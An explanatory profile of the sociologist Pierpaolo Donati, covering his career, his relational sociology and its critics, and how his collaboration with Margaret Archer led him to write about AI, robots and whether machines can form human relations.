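# Pierpaolo Donati: career, relational sociology and the turn to AI and robots

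## Who is Pierpaolo Donati, and what has he done in his career?

Pierpaolo Donati (born 30 September 1946) is an Italian sociologist who spent his working life at the University of Bologna. He founded relational sociology, which holds that society consists of the relations between people, and that these relations are real and have effects of their own. For most of his career he specialized in the Italian family and also wrote about health care and the welfare state. From the late 2010s he used the same theory to study how artificial intelligence and robots affect human relations, which brought him readers interested in AI.

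### Education and influences

Donati comes from Budrio, a small town 17 kilometres from Bologna. He enrolled in physics at the University of Bologna but moved after two years to the faculty of political sciences, where he graduated in 1970 and later held his chair. His first research job was in Milan, on a study of Italian entrepreneurs for the country's National Research Council.

Between 1974 and 1978, Donati attended summer schools run at the University of Essex by the European Consortium for Political Research, an association of political science departments. These were short courses, though some profiles list Essex beside Bologna under "education", as if he had taken a second degree there. Profiles also list two academic advisers, the Bologna sociologist Achille Ardigò and James A. Davis, an American specialist in survey research. Davis may seem a surprising adviser to readers who know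 only Donati's theoretical books, but Donati later directed many national surveys.

Donati gives the best account of what he was reading in those years in *Building a Relational Theory of Society*, his seventeen-page chapter in *Sociologists in a Global Age* (Deflem, 2007). For that book, Deflem asked sociologists, including Saskia Sassen and Piotr Sztompka, to describe how they came into the discipline and the intellectual and political surroundings they worked in. Morandi, a scholar at Verona who has written introductions to Donati's thought, refers readers to the chapter for Donati's biography. In it, Donati presents sociology as a vocation. He wanted sociology to help reform society along humanistic lines, and he credits Jacques Maritain, Felice Balbo and Ardigò with his picture of what the reformed society would be like.

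Maritain was a French Catholic philosopher and a leading proponent of personalism, the view that the human person, who is free but grows up and lives in communities, matters more than the state or the market. Balbo, an Italian philosopher, tried in the 1940s to reconcile Catholic faith with communist politics and later abandoned the attempt. Donati knew Maritain and Balbo through their writing, while Ardigò was his teacher.

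Ardigò, born in 1921, belonged to the generation that rebuilt Italian public life after the war. Cipolla and Kopsaj trace his outlook to the Catholic student federation, where he met the ideas of the French personalists Maritain and Emmanuel Mounier, and then to the Resistance, in which he fought alongside his brothers. Ardigò called the Resistance the crucial moment, because once fascism was gone the task was to build a new society. Cesareo (2021), in *L'impegno scientifico, politico e civile di Achille Ardigò*, remembers Ardigò as his own principal teacher, in life as well as in science, and says he served in politics and public institutions alongside his university work. So Donati got his personalism both from Maritain's books and from Ardigò, a sociologist who had taken it into politics.

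The theories available in Italy around 1970 fitted this programme badly. Marxism was a dominant current in Italy and much of Europe, but Donati thought it an ideology rather than a scientific analysis of society. He was much more attracted to the Frankfurt School, the German group of Marx-influenced critics that included Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, mostly for its attack on capitalism and on positivism (roughly, the belief that the social sciences should copy the natural ones). But he did not become a critical theorist. He wanted to build a general theory, and his model was Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who described society as a system whose parts each perform a function. Italian universities showed little interest in Parsons. Donati liked how systematically and rationally Parsons set out the discipline, but objected that he treated North American society as the most advanced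 on an evolutionary scale, and so as the model for everyone else. In much of his later work, Donati tries to build a general theory without that assumption.

He published this account at about sixty, long after the theory was in print, and memoirs of that kind tend to make a career look more direct than it was. Still, the order of his publications gives his account some support. Ten books on families, women, health and social policy had appeared under his name before the first edition of his introduction to relational sociology in 1983, so his wish to be useful seems to have come before the theory.

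### Research on family, health and welfare

Donati became a full professor in 1980 and taught until 2016, covering social theory as well as the family, health, citizenship, welfare and social services. His own list, *Books of Pierpaolo Donati*, has 108 titles from 1975 to 2013. He edited 70 of them, alone or with colleagues, so other researchers wrote many of the chapters. The other 38 include co-written books and revised editions of earlier ones, and the last item on the list was still in press. This is still a very large output, and Routledge, one of his publishers, credits him with more than 600 works of all kinds. But he organised research at least as much as he wrote it up alone.

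Donati has studied the family throughout his career. His first book, published in 1975, is a textbook on the sociology of the family. His second, written with Ardigò in 1976, examines how far people's values changed or held steady in a community that was industrialising quickly from its own resources. From 1989 he edited a series of national reports for Cisf, a family research centre in Milan, through which he regularly described Italian families to policymakers. Twelve reports appeared under his direction, one every two years until 2007 and then two more in 2010 and 2012. Each of the later reports had a theme. The fifth covered the roles of men and women in the home, the seventh the growing variety of family forms, the ninth the conflict between family and work, and the eleventh the cost of children and the kind of welfare system families need as a result.

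Donati was never neutral about the family. *Perché "la" famiglia?* ("Why 'the' family?"), published in 2008, has the definite article in quotation marks because he holds that the family has a form of its own and is more than a label for whatever households people set up. In a 2013 book, he calls the family the "genome" that keeps society alive. Readers who think family forms are a matter of convention will see this as a moral position as well as a finding, and Donati would probably not deny it, since he had set out to reform society.

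His work on welfare starts from a question in the title of a 1978 book, whether the choice between public and private had come to an end. He and Ardigò edited a volume on social policy in 1981, and in 1984 he published *Risposte alla crisi dello Stato sociale* ("Responses to the crisis of the welfare state"). Over the following decades he focused more and more on organizations between the state and the market, such as voluntary associations, cooperatives, non-profit clinics and schools, and family associations. He calls this sector the *privato sociale*, or "social private". He edited fifteen of the listed volumes with his colleague Ivo Colozzi, most of them about this sector. They cover non-profit health care, associations as a source of social capital (the trust and mutual help that people can draw on), and how state schools compare with social private ones. Another is about subsidiarity,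 a principle of Catholic social thought that larger bodies such as the state should help families and associations do their own work rather than take it over.

Donati's third line of research was health. In 1983 he edited a book subtitled "from the sociology of medicine to the sociology of health", which presumably meant a shift in focus from doctors and hospitals to everyone who looks after people's health, including relatives. A manual of health sociology followed in 1987 and was translated into Spanish in 1994.

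Donati carried out this research through several institutions. At Bologna he directed CEPOSS. *Dr. Pierpaolo Donati*, a profile from UIC Barcelona, which later honoured him, gives the centre's full name as the Centre of Studies in Social Policy and the Sociology of Health. An undated profile by the Social Trends Institute adds that he chaired Bologna's doctoral course in sociology, edited the journal *Sociologia e Politiche Sociali*, and founded CIRS, a network for joint empirical research by universities.

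The same profile names him as director of the National Observatory on the Family, the role that brought him closest to government. A researcher who worked for the Observatory in 2004 describes it, in a curriculum vitae at the University of Bologna, as a joint project of Bologna's city council and the Ministry of Labour and Social Policy, with Donati as scientific director. The researcher worked there on support for births, local help for people caring for relatives, and income supplements. In 2008 Donati co-edited an Observatory volume that set out a plan for family policy, so by then he was drafting proposals for the state as well as studying its policies.

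### Offices and honours

Donati's peers elected him president of the Italian Sociological Association, a post he held from 1995 to 1998. He then served on the board of the International Institute of Sociology, a much older worldwide body, as counsellor and auditor for the 2001–2005 term. The Social Trends Institute dates that appointment to 2000, perhaps because he was chosen the year before the term began.

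Most of Donati's honours relate to the family. The United Nations made him a patron of its International Year of the Family in 1994. In 2009 he received the San Benedetto Prize, for the promotion of life in Europe, and an honorary doctorate from the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome. UIC Barcelona gave him a second honorary doctorate in 2017 for his studies of the family and social policy. His one major prize for theory is the 2015 Cheryl Frank Memorial Prize, for a book he wrote with the British sociologist Margaret Archer.

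Profiles differ on what Donati was professor of. UIC Barcelona lists "Philosophy", which looks like a mistake, since Donati and his publishers consistently say sociology. The Social Trends Institute lists sociology of the family, while a library record, RelBib's *Donati, Pierpaolo 1946-*, lists sociology of cultural and communicative processes. These two are compatible, because Italian universities assign each chair to an official disciplinary field. Sociology of cultural and communicative processes is one such field, and a professor in it may well teach sociology of the family.

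### The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences

In 1997 John Paul II appointed Donati to the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, which was then three years old. Non-specialists are more likely to have heard of this position than of his others, and most likely to misunderstand it. John Paul II (1994), in *Discours du Saint-Père Jean-Paul II*, told the Academy's first members that he had wanted a body of specialists from all over the world. He had announced the idea in 1991, the centenary of *Rerum Novarum*, the papal letter on the condition of workers that began modern Catholic social teaching.

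In the Academy's founding document, *Socialium Scientiarum*, John Paul II (1994) concedes that it is not the Church's business to give technical answers to economic and political problems, and argues that the Church therefore needs a steady exchange with people who study them. Under Article 1 of its statutes, the Academy promotes the social, economic, political and legal sciences, and by doing so supplies material from which the Church can develop its social doctrine.

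The Academy's mandate is only to supply material, and popes and bishops decide what becomes teaching. A paper by an academician carries only its author's authority, so what Donati writes about robots in an Academy volume is his own opinion. According to an older Holy See profile, the Academy is autonomous but works closely with the Vatican department responsible for justice and peace. The profile gives the membership as between 20 and 40. At the time there were 31 members from 24 countries, whom the pope had chosen for their competence in a social discipline, regardless of religious denomination.

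The pope appoints each "ordinary" (full) member, and the Vatican makes the name public. The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2020) announced the appointments of the Chilean sociologist Pedro Morandé and Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Leo XIV appointed the political philosopher Adrian Pabst in December 2025, according to InfoVaticana's *Adrian Pabst is appointed ordinary member of the Pontifical Academy* (2025). A seat reflects scholarly standing and some sympathy with the Academy's purpose, but it is not a clerical post and does not prove that the Vatican endorses a member's theories.

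The Academy also mattered to Donati because of the people he worked with there. GCatholic's *Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences* lists Archer as the Academy's president from 2014 to 2019, followed by the economist Stefano Zamagni, who also taught at Bologna. The Academy's website has listed Donati as an ordinary academician, but it is unclear whether he still has a seat in late 2026, at the age of eighty.

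### After 2016

Donati no longer holds a regular chair at Bologna. A 2017 article gives his title as "Professor Alma Mater", which the university uses for retired professors who keep a working connection with it, and the author's note in his 2021 book, *Transcending Modernity with Relational Thinking*, gives the same title.

Donati has continued to publish since retiring, including another long article on the family in the *Italian Journal of Sociology of Education* in 2023. Opus Dei's *C'è ancora un futuro per la cultura cristiana* reports on an event in Bologna where he presented a later book, *Una cultura che trasforma il mondo* ("A culture that transforms the world"), and argued that a shared good is more than the sum of individual goods.

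PROS-TI, a study centre within the IPSSER foundation, grew out of research by a network of Italian scholars who work with Donati's ideas. Its *Purpose of the Center* commits it to proposing interventions as well as analysing society, which recalls the useful sociology of his youth. The programme in its *Activities of the Center* begins with topics he had taught for forty years, such as the family, education, work and welfare, and now includes artificial intelligence and robotics.

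## What is relational sociology, and what do his main books argue?

Relational sociology starts from Donati's claim that society does not "have" relations but "is" relation, whereas most people would describe a society as a large number of individuals who have relations with one another. An orchestra, for example, can still exist and keep its own sound after every player has been replaced over forty years, but there is no orchestra if the same players all go home to practise alone. The difference lies in how the players relate to one another, and Donati wants sociologists to study such relations directly. In *Social life and the enigma of the relationship* (2019), he summarises the idea by saying that relations are made "by" individuals, but not "of" them.

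### The relation as a third thing

Donati's argument starts with two people, whom he calls Ego and Alter. Each acts with the other in mind and attaches some meaning to what they are doing, such as the hope of a friendship. Donati calls this side of the relation *refero* (Latin for "I refer"). Over time, they also become tied to each other through favours and expectations that neither can drop at will, which he calls *religo* ("I bind"). When the two sides combine and settle, something new exists between the two people, which he calls a "third".

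In *An Outline of Relational Sociology from a Critical, Analytical and Realist Viewpoint*, Donati uses friendship as his example because neither of the usual explanations fits it. Nobody can be a friend alone, so friendship is not a fact about either person, and nobody can impose it on them from outside. Yet it changes both of them. One might turn down a job in another city, for example, and the other might find that acquaintances now invite them as a pair, though neither had planned for this. Friendship is therefore "emergent", meaning that it arises from its parts but has properties and effects that they lack. Donati credits this insight to the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who was the first to see it and called it *Wechselwirkung*, or reciprocal effect.

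Donati rejects both methodological individualism, which builds society up from the choices of individuals, and holism, which explains individuals by the whole they belong to. Max Weber, on the individualist side, defined a social relationship as the probability that people will act with regard to one another. Donati objects that this definition leaves nothing between the people themselves. His best argument against both views concerns why decent parents sometimes raise delinquents, while some addicts and criminals raise honest children. An individualist would look at each parent's character, and a holist at class or neighbourhood. Donati answers that, other things being equal, how the children turn out depends mostly on the relation between the parents. He says that empirical research supports this, but he names no study at that point, and such a strong claim needs one.

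Donati has better evidence that the third exists than that it has causal power. In *Quelle sociologie relationnelle?*, Donati (2017) relies on work from the 1980s that separates what Ego brings to a relation, what Alter brings, and what comes from their interaction. Researchers can measure the first two in individuals, but can detect the last only by studying the pair as a unit. Suppose a man is warm with everyone else and a woman draws warmth out of everyone else, but they are cold with each other. The coldness then belongs to the pair, which shows that pairs have properties that individuals do not. Most disputes about Donati's theory concern the further claim that such a property is a reality with causal powers.

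Relations also affect other relations, as when a mother's marriage affects how she treats her son. Donati counts them with a formula, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* people. Applying the formula again to those pairs counts the relations between them, and a third application counts the relations between those relations. A family of three has three relations at each level, nine in all. A family of four has 6, 15 and 105, or 126 in all. Nobody could study all of these, and Donati concedes that researchers have to select.

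Donati set out his basic position in *Introduzione alla sociologia relazionale* ("Introduction to relational sociology"), published in 1983 and enlarged in 1986. He meant it as a general framework to connect the best existing theories without replacing them, and he already called his position "relational realism" in the book. A Spanish reviewer, in *Lessico della sociologia relazionale* (2017), credits him with coining the term "relational sociology".

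Donati's realism is close to critical realism, the philosophy of the British thinker Roy Bhaskar, who held that social structures are real and have causal powers of their own. Bhaskar distinguished what people observe, what actually happens, and the underlying powers that may or may not have visible effects. Donati applies this distinction to a group of strangers in the street. An observer first sees only a crowd, then asks what holds the people together (are they a work team, or tourists?), and finally asks what the group could become.

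### Four parts of every relation

If a relation is real, it should have a structure. Donati took his account of that structure from Parsons, his early model, who held that every social system must solve four problems, known by their initials as AGIL. In *Teoria relazionale della società* ("Relational theory of society", 1991), Donati spends nearly 130 pages rebuilding this scheme. He keeps the letters but uses them for the contents of a relation instead of the needs of a system.

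| | Parsons: a system must | Donati: a relation has | In an orchestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | adapt, by finding resources | means | instruments, a hall, salaries, rehearsal time |
| G | attain goals | a purpose in its situation | playing a Mahler symphony on Friday |
| I | integrate its parts | norms | following the conductor, not drowning the soloist |
| L | maintain its underlying ("latent") values | a guiding value | the conviction that this music deserves to be played well |

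The purpose and the value make up the *refero* side, and the means and norms the *religo* side. The value is the reason people think the purpose is worth pursuing, and it is the hardest to observe because they seldom state it. But it can determine what kind of relation they have. If the same musicians spent a morning recording music for a car advertisement, they would still bring their instruments and follow a conductor. But if they were there only for the fee, Donati would call it a different relation. His own example is a doctor and a patient who start talking about their lives. The appointments continue, but at some point the relation stops being therapy and becomes a friendship.

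Donati also uses AGIL to look for gaps in other people's theories. Richard Titmuss, the British scholar of social policy, distinguished three types of welfare, which Donati assigns to the family (L), the market (A) and the state (G). This leaves I empty, so he adds the welfare that voluntary associations provide. He does the same with T. H. Marshall's three kinds of citizens' rights (civil, political and social). Here L is missing, so he adds human rights, such as a child's right to grow up in a family rather than an institution.

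The first of these results is useful, because Titmuss did neglect associations, which Donati knew well. But the method has a weakness, because anyone who starts with four boxes will always find something missing from a list of three. The boxes are also rather loosely defined. Donati puts institutional welfare under G when he discusses Titmuss and under I when he discusses Marshall. He may have reasons for this (one case is about organisations and the other about rights), but he doesn't give them, so a reader might suspect that he puts it in whichever box is empty.

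In the practical part of the 1991 book, Donati argues that social workers should help people change the relations that produce a problem, without directing them from above. One method he recommends is the family group conference, in which relatives, friends and neighbours meet to draw up a plan for a child at risk.

### Relational goods and evils

The purpose of such work is to produce what Donati calls relational goods. These are benefits that exist only in a relation, so people can only produce and enjoy them together. A seat at a concert is a private good, since one person occupies it. A free broadcast is close to a public good, because one more listener takes nothing from the others. The understanding that lets eighty musicians slow down together without a signal is a third kind, a relational good. No player can buy it or take it to another orchestra. Donati adds that a relational good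 is more than a warm feeling, although warmth may come with it, and that nothing else can replace it.

Relational evils have the same structure, and he thinks they are the more likely outcome. For example, the orchestra's managers might cut rehearsal time (A) but keep the same programme (G). To prevent mistakes they tighten the rules (I), and the players, who now feel policed, begin to work only for the salary (L). Each section blames another for wrong entries. The result is a distrust that no one wanted and no one can remove alone. Replacing the conductor might not help if the new one inherits the same hours and rules. The theory is useful in practice because it directs attention to the arrangement when everyone is looking for a culprit.

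It is less clear what makes a relational good morally good. Members of a criminal gang produce and enjoy loyalty together, so their loyalty fits the definition. Donati partly deals with this by also judging a relation by its consequences for the wider network around it. He also says that relational goods are morally good when they feed a "civilizing process", and that sociologists therefore cannot avoid evaluating what they study. But this standard is not part of the definition, and people who disagree about what is civilized will disagree about which relational goods meet it.

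### The theological matrix and the relational society

In *La matrice teologica della società* ("The theological matrix of society", 2010), Donati took up the question of where such standards come from. He adds the claim that relations have a ground outside society. In his view, ideas such as human dignity and the common good point to realities that no legal definition fully captures. He argues that people need a set of symbols about what is ultimately real to see these realities, which is why he calls the set theological.

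He later explained the issue by contrasting Niklas Luhmann and Thomas Aquinas. Luhmann, the German systems theorist, wrote that social systems form even if there is no God. Aquinas taught that if one took relation away from God, nothing would be left, and Donati concludes from this that a created world is relational throughout. Donati partly agrees with both. He accepts Luhmann's view that relations arise through ordinary historical causes, but holds that their potential to exist at all comes from something transcendent. He then proposes a thesis for testing, that relations rooted in the transcendent generate relational goods that other relations do not. In the same passage, he allows that they can also generate relational evils, which leaves little to test unless someone compares how often each occurs. The rest of the theory does not seem to need this part, since an orchestra of atheists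 also has a guiding value.

*Relational Sociology* (Donati, 2011) gave English readers their first systematic account of the theory. The publisher describes the book as a case of "simultaneous invention", in which Bhaskar worked down from the philosophy of science, Donati worked up from sociology, and they arrived at compatible versions of critical realism. The book also describes a change in how societies order themselves, which Donati calls relational differentiation. He sees spheres of life separating by the kind of relation they require, whereas older theorists thought modern societies divide by function, with one institution for each task. Paid care and care by a relative, for example, may perform the same function but differ in ways that matter to the patient.

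In *Transcending Modernity with Relational Thinking* (2021) he turned this into a theory of history. Modern politics, he argues, swings between freedom ("lib") and control ("lab"), which in practice means between the market and the state. Each corrects the other's excesses, but neither takes the relation itself into account. In everyday life, people treat their relations rather like money, exchanging them for something better when they can. Donati thinks this arrangement is wearing out and an "aftermodern" or relational society is emerging, in which people judge changes by their effect on relations. Schools would aim first to help young people relate well to others, and only then to promote individual achievement. Courts would try to reconcile offenders with their victims.

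Donati acknowledges that society could also get permanently worse. Still, the evidence for the society he sees emerging is thin. Associations, public-private partnerships and online sharing all exist, but alongside markets and states that show no sign of declining. The book works better as a description of what Donati would like to see encouraged than as a forecast.

### The quarrel with the relationists

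By 2011 there were other relational sociologists, but Donati thought most of them, whom he calls "relationists", had misunderstood relations. The American Mustafa Emirbayer had published a manifesto for relational sociology in 1997, and Donati complains that Emirbayer never defines a relation in it and writes only about transactions. François Dépelteau and Christopher Powell, who worked in Canada, edited two volumes on relational sociology in 2013 and described the field as "something like a patchwork of knowledge about social relations".

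Critics object that Donati makes relations too rigid and loads them with moral values. The objection about rigidity is serious. Dépelteau (2017), in *Toward a Processual-Relational Adaptation of “Substantialist” Sociology*, starts from Émile Durkheim's idea that social facts are things. He argues that such concepts lead sociologists to mistake human activity for an object, set "society" against "individuals", and treat the object as determining what people do. He proposes keeping the old explanations where they are useful and rewriting them as processes. In *From the concept of "trans-action" to a process-relational sociology*, he rejects social "substances" and describes interdependent actors who produce social life together. On this view, an orchestra is people playing together, and no separate entity makes them play.

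Donati answers with Gregory Bateson's image of a river, in which the water shapes the banks that guide it. Dépelteau had written that "We never get involved twice in the same social process", whether a couple or a classroom. Donati agrees that the water changes, but says that one can step twice into the same river, which stays the same entity while its features change. He thinks Dépelteau looks only at the phase in which people interact and misses the structure they leave behind, a point he takes from his collaborator Margaret Archer's theory.

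This answers the charge of rigidity fairly well. A violinist who joins the orchestra will face a seating order and habits that she had no part in making, and it would be odd to call them merely her transactions. Dépelteau could reply that the habits last only because the other players repeat them every day. Donati accepts that relations cannot work without people, so their positions are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. They still differ on whether the pattern has effects beyond those of the people repeating it, and the river analogy doesn't settle that. Donati also appeals to quantum physics, but a finding about particles and measurement is not evidence about families.

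Donati accepts that his sociology carries moral values but denies that this is a fault. He says a sociologist should be impartial and should not apply a ready-made ethics to the data, but cannot be morally neutral about such things as human rights. Many sociologists share this respectable position, but it does not answer the objection when the values are built into a definition. Donati's definition of the family, for example, includes certain relations between the sexes and the generations, so research that uses it will tend to find something missing in households that do not fit. He also criticises fellow realists for treating gender roles as entirely changeable, though elsewhere he lists the recognition of love between people of the same sex among human rights, so his position is less uniform than either admirers or critics might expect.

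Reza Azarian, who has written a book on the American network theorist Harrison White, objects that Donati adds little to White. Donati replies that White loses individual identities in the network, because he defines each person by ties to others who are defined in the same way. Donati insists on distinguishing what Ego, Alter and the relation each contribute. This distinction and the place he gives to values set him apart from White, which partly answers the objection. But his evidence that the contributions can be separated is a paper by Tony Tam in the journal *Social Networks*, which suggests that network analysts could make the same correction with their own tools.

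Frédéric Vandenberghe, a sociologist in Rio de Janeiro, doubts that Donati has overcome functionalism, which explains institutions by what they do for society. In *The Relation as Magical Operator*, he divides relational sociology into a structural wing and a processual one. He thinks a general theory should unite them, but he sees none available. Donati believes he has one, because he treats relations as processes at one moment and structures at another.

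Donati replies at length on functionalism. He traces it from Durkheim through Parsons to Luhmann and argues that it never found a place for what serves no function, such as a gift that expects no return or an appeal to justice. Terenzi (2008), in *Relación social y realismo crítico en la obra de Pierpaolo Donati*, likewise stresses that Donati's theory requires the presence of the human in social relations. Donati wants to keep functional analysis as part of a wider, "supra-functional" one. This works for single relations, where A, G, I and L are things that people bring with them and that often clash, but it works less well for whole societies. To find that Titmuss had left out a sector, Donati had to assume that a society has four needs and that something must meet each of them, which resembles Parsons's own reasoning.

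Gross complains of obscurity, and Donati answers this criticism least well. He says that a complex reality needs a complex theory, which is true, but a complex theory can still be explicit. He writes functionalism as an equation, *y* = *f*(*x*), in which a social fact *y* depends on certain factors *x*, and proposes to replace the function *f* with a relation *R*. He then says that the functions and general meaning of *R* are not discernible. An economist with an unknown function would at least try to estimate it. Donati's examples, the friends and the doctor with a talkative patient, are much clearer than his formulas and are a better place for a new reader to start.

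## How did work with Margaret Archer lead him to AI and robots?

Donati began writing about AI as a member of a research group that Margaret Archer (1943–2023) had gathered. By then the two had worked together for about ten years, and each had borrowed from the other's theory. Donati still analyses machines with her concepts, although he and Archer came to disagree about what a robot could be.

### Archer's career and theories

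Archer started as a sociologist of education. She took her doctorate at the London School of Economics in 1967, worked in Paris with Pierre Bourdieu, and spent most of her career at the University of Warwick. She was the first woman to preside over the International Sociological Association, from 1986 to 1990. She became one of the main theorists of critical realism. Morgan, in *Contributions to Realist Social Theory*, notes that she was a Catholic who, unusually for a social scientist, argued for realism and religious belief together. She was a founding member of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, which Donati joined later.

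After Warwick she founded the Centre for Social Ontology in Lausanne, to study what kinds of things society consists of. ISRF's *Professor Margaret Archer* dates the centre to 2011, while her publisher gives 2013. She directed it until 2017 and was president of the Academy from April 2014 to March 2019.

Archer's best-known idea is morphogenesis, the process by which social forms change. She developed it from her studies of how the French and English school systems came about. In each cycle, people inherit arrangements they did not make, act within them for their own reasons, and either change them or leave them much as they were. Her simplest example is Cuba's literacy campaign after the revolution, in which each person who could read was to teach one who could not, so that the number of readers doubled in every round. A country where 5 per cent can read needs five rounds to reach everybody,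 while one that starts at 25 per cent needs only two. Even if people in both countries are equally keen, the first takes longer because of the literacy rate it inherited from earlier generations.

The literacy example is a clearer argument than Donati's river that structures constrain the people who live in them. But a literacy rate is a count of individuals, so a methodological individualist could accept the whole example. It doesn't show that relations have powers of their own, which is the claim Donati cared about.

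Archer's other theory concerns how inherited circumstances affect what a person does. In *What is a person?*, an essay on her work, Donati (2024) contrasts this theory with a two-step model that he finds in much of sociology. In that model, circumstances shape the situation, and the sociologist then assumes a motive, such as self-interest or habit. Archer objected that this leaves out the person's own view of what matters. She added a step in which people work out their concerns and plans in an inner conversation, a capacity she called reflexivity. Two people in the same situation can therefore act quite differently.

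From interviews, Archer distinguished four ways of conducting this conversation. Suppose four people are each offered a better job in another city:

- A "communicative" reflexive talks it over with family and friends before deciding, and tends to stay.
- An "autonomous" reflexive decides alone and goes, and is the most likely of the four to rise socially.
- A "meta-reflexive" wonders whether the job is worth doing at all, and may move sideways into something that fits their ideals better.
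- A "fractured" reflexive goes over the question again and again, becoming more distressed and no closer to a decision.

### What each took from the other

Archer wrote much about how societies change but less about what holds people together. In *The Reflexive Imperative and Relational Reflexivity*, Carrigan attributes this gap to critical realism as a whole, which took its preoccupation with change partly from Marxism. He says Archer turned to Donati to fill the gap, particularly to his idea of relational goods and evils.

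Archer applied the idea in *The Reflexive Imperative* (2012), a study of how students had developed different kinds of reflexivity. A small group, the "identifiers", had grown up with so much trust and affection at home that they took little interest in the new opportunities at university and kept close to people like themselves. The "rejectors" had experienced domination or exploitation and mostly wanted to get away, often without knowing where to. Many of the "independents" had parents who were divorced or on bad terms, and had learned early to look after themselves. The largest group, the "disengaged", came from stable but tense homes and had already begun looking for something better, usually a cause. Archer relied on what the students said about their families, so she couldn't separate the relation from their memory of it. Still, she made better use of the concept here than Donati had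 with his equations.

Donati had described the parts of a relation in detail, but his account of how one pattern of relations turns into another was less developed. Archer's cycles gave him a sequence for this change. He also adopted her concept of reflexivity and added "relational reflexivity", in which people deliberate about the relation itself as well as about themselves.

Their first major joint publication was *Pursuing the Common Good* (2008), which they edited for the Academy. It is about how solidarity can work with subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that Donati had long applied to welfare. In 2010 they appeared together in an Italian collection on reflexivity, and Donati wrote a chapter for an English one that Archer edited. The same year, Archer published an article in the *Journal of Critical Realism* arguing that critical realism and relational sociology complement each other.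 The article helped introduce Donati to English-speaking realists a year before his *Relational Sociology* came out.

### *The Relational Subject*

The collaboration produced its main theoretical work, *The Relational Subject*, in 2015. In the introduction, Donati and Archer say that sociologists should explain where a society has come from, what it is like now, where it is going and what is to be done. They think most self-described relational sociologists have given up on this. They also object to theories that merge structure and agency so closely that nobody can examine how one affects the other, a mistake Archer called "central conflation". Their main example is the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who also described a modern "pure relationship" that lasts only as long as both partners get satisfaction from it. They think this account leaves out the relational goods that the partners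 produce together.

The book's central question is what makes several people a "we". Three philosophers had given influential answers. John Searle held that each person has, in their own mind, an intention of the form "we intend". Margaret Gilbert held that people become a "plural subject" when they make a joint commitment that none of them can cancel alone. Raimo Tuomela described people thinking and acting in a "we-mode", taking the group's standpoint and pursuing aims its members collectively accept.

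Donati and Archer reply that people can form a "we" without thinking the same thing. When a couple say they want to move to the country, one may be picturing a garden and the other a smaller mortgage, and neither can check what the other has in mind. They are still a couple because their life together has produced relational goods, such as trust and the ability to rely on each other, which each of them values and acts to protect. The same applies to relational evils. A couple who agree about nothing may both have to deal every day with the distrust between them. Strangers in a queue may all think "we want this to move faster", but they have no such relation.

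Donati and Archer's argument is strongest against Searle, who allowed that someone could have a "we" intention even if the other people did not exist. It works less well against Gilbert, since a joint commitment already ties people to one another and doesn't require matching private thoughts. The couple's concern for their trust is also a state of mind, so Donati and Archer keep thought in the account but change what it is about, from a shared plan to the relation and its effects. This change matters because the effects can surprise both partners.

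Donati and Archer shared the Cheryl Frank Memorial Prize for the book. Donati later applied a test from it to robots, asking whether they can form a "we" by reflecting on themselves and on the relation.

### Four volumes on the future of the human

Archer's group, which included sociologists, philosophers, economists and scholars of international relations, had meanwhile written five volumes on social morphogenesis. The group asked what a society would be like if change finally prevailed over stability. Donati's chapter in the first volume, published in 2013, was about "relational steering", which means guiding a social network by attending to the relations in it. He later proposed the same approach for AI.

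Carrigan and Porpora (2022), in *A critical realist critique of Rosi Braidotti’s Posthumanism*, recall that the members reached no consensus but kept returning to emerging technology and whether it challenges what it is to be human. They describe the move to a new project on these themes as more or less inevitable. The project began in 2017 and became the series *The Future of the Human*, four volumes published between 2019 and 2021. Donati and Archer each wrote a chapter for every volume.

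Donati's first chapter was "Transcending the Human: Why, Where, and How?", in *Realist Responses to Post-Human Society*. In it he asks whether people get beyond their limits by enhancing themselves with technology or through their relations with one another. His chapter in the second volume, *Post-Human Institutions and Organizations*, was "The Digital Matrix and the Hybridisation of Society", about what happens to institutions, especially the family, as people mix digital ways of operating with their own. Archer's chapter in that volume was about whether an AI could be a person.

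Carrigan, in *New Book*, presents the third volume as a defence of humanity against post-humanist and transhumanist claims. It opens with Donati's "Being Human (or What?) in the Digital Matrix Land", on what becomes of human identity when digital technology is the environment people live in. The chapter's subtitle refers to "the Humanted", a coinage that apparently means an augmented human. Archer's chapter is called "Can Humans and AI Robots be Friends?". For the last volume, *What is Essential to Being Human?*, Archer and Maccarini (2021) invited contributors to consider whether humans have an essence that robots could not share. Donati called his chapter "Relational Essentialism", which suggests that he looked for this essence in relations.

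### The Vatican conference of May 2019

Archer could also pursue the subject at the Academy, and an obituary on the International Sociological Association's *Executive Committee 2018-2022/23* page credits her with putting AI on the agenda there. Others at the Vatican shared her interest. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a separate body, had held a conference on the power and limits of AI in December 2016, and a workshop on AI and democracy followed in March 2018.

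The two academies then jointly organised a conference, "Robotics, AI and Humanity", on 16 and 17 May 2019. Gomes (2019), in *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence*, lists work, medicine, warfare and the social effects of relations between people and robots among the topics. Archer, whose term as president had ended seven weeks earlier, gave a paper on whether humans and robots could be friends.

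Donati (2019) answered her in *The dream of transcending the human through the digital matrix*, which the journal *Scientia et Fides* received on 12 June, less than four weeks after the conference. He cites Archer's paper but rejects its conclusion, arguing that what is distinctively human lies in relations between people and not in an individual's capacity to reflect.

The conference led to a book, *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (von Braun, Archer and colleagues, 2021), which included both sides. Archer's chapter on friendship and Donati's on how AI changes human relations appear in the same part. The editors say that they wanted to bring conflicting positions together, and that most contributors denied that robots could be persons. Donati shared the majority view, but Archer, one of the four editors, did not.

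### What prompted the turn

In his chapter for the conference book, Donati says he took up the topic partly because of a debate in France about robots in homes for the elderly, which ended with the question of whether technology could produce a human relationship. He also places the chapter within the framework of *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 letter on the environment, which treats ecological and social problems as a single crisis because "everything is intimately related". Both fit his interests well, since he had studied care for decades and the letter's emphasis on relationships is close to that of relational sociology.

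But the French article he cites dates from February 2019, when Archer's group had been working on the new series for about two years. It may explain why he wrote that particular chapter, but it can't be what first interested him in machines. *Laudato si'* came early enough, but he presents it as cultural background and does not say that it led him to AI. The order of publications suggests that the group did, since its members chose a new subject in 2017 and Donati's run of writing on AI followed. It is harder to say who persuaded whom, because he had taken part in the earlier project and may well have helped to choose the next one.

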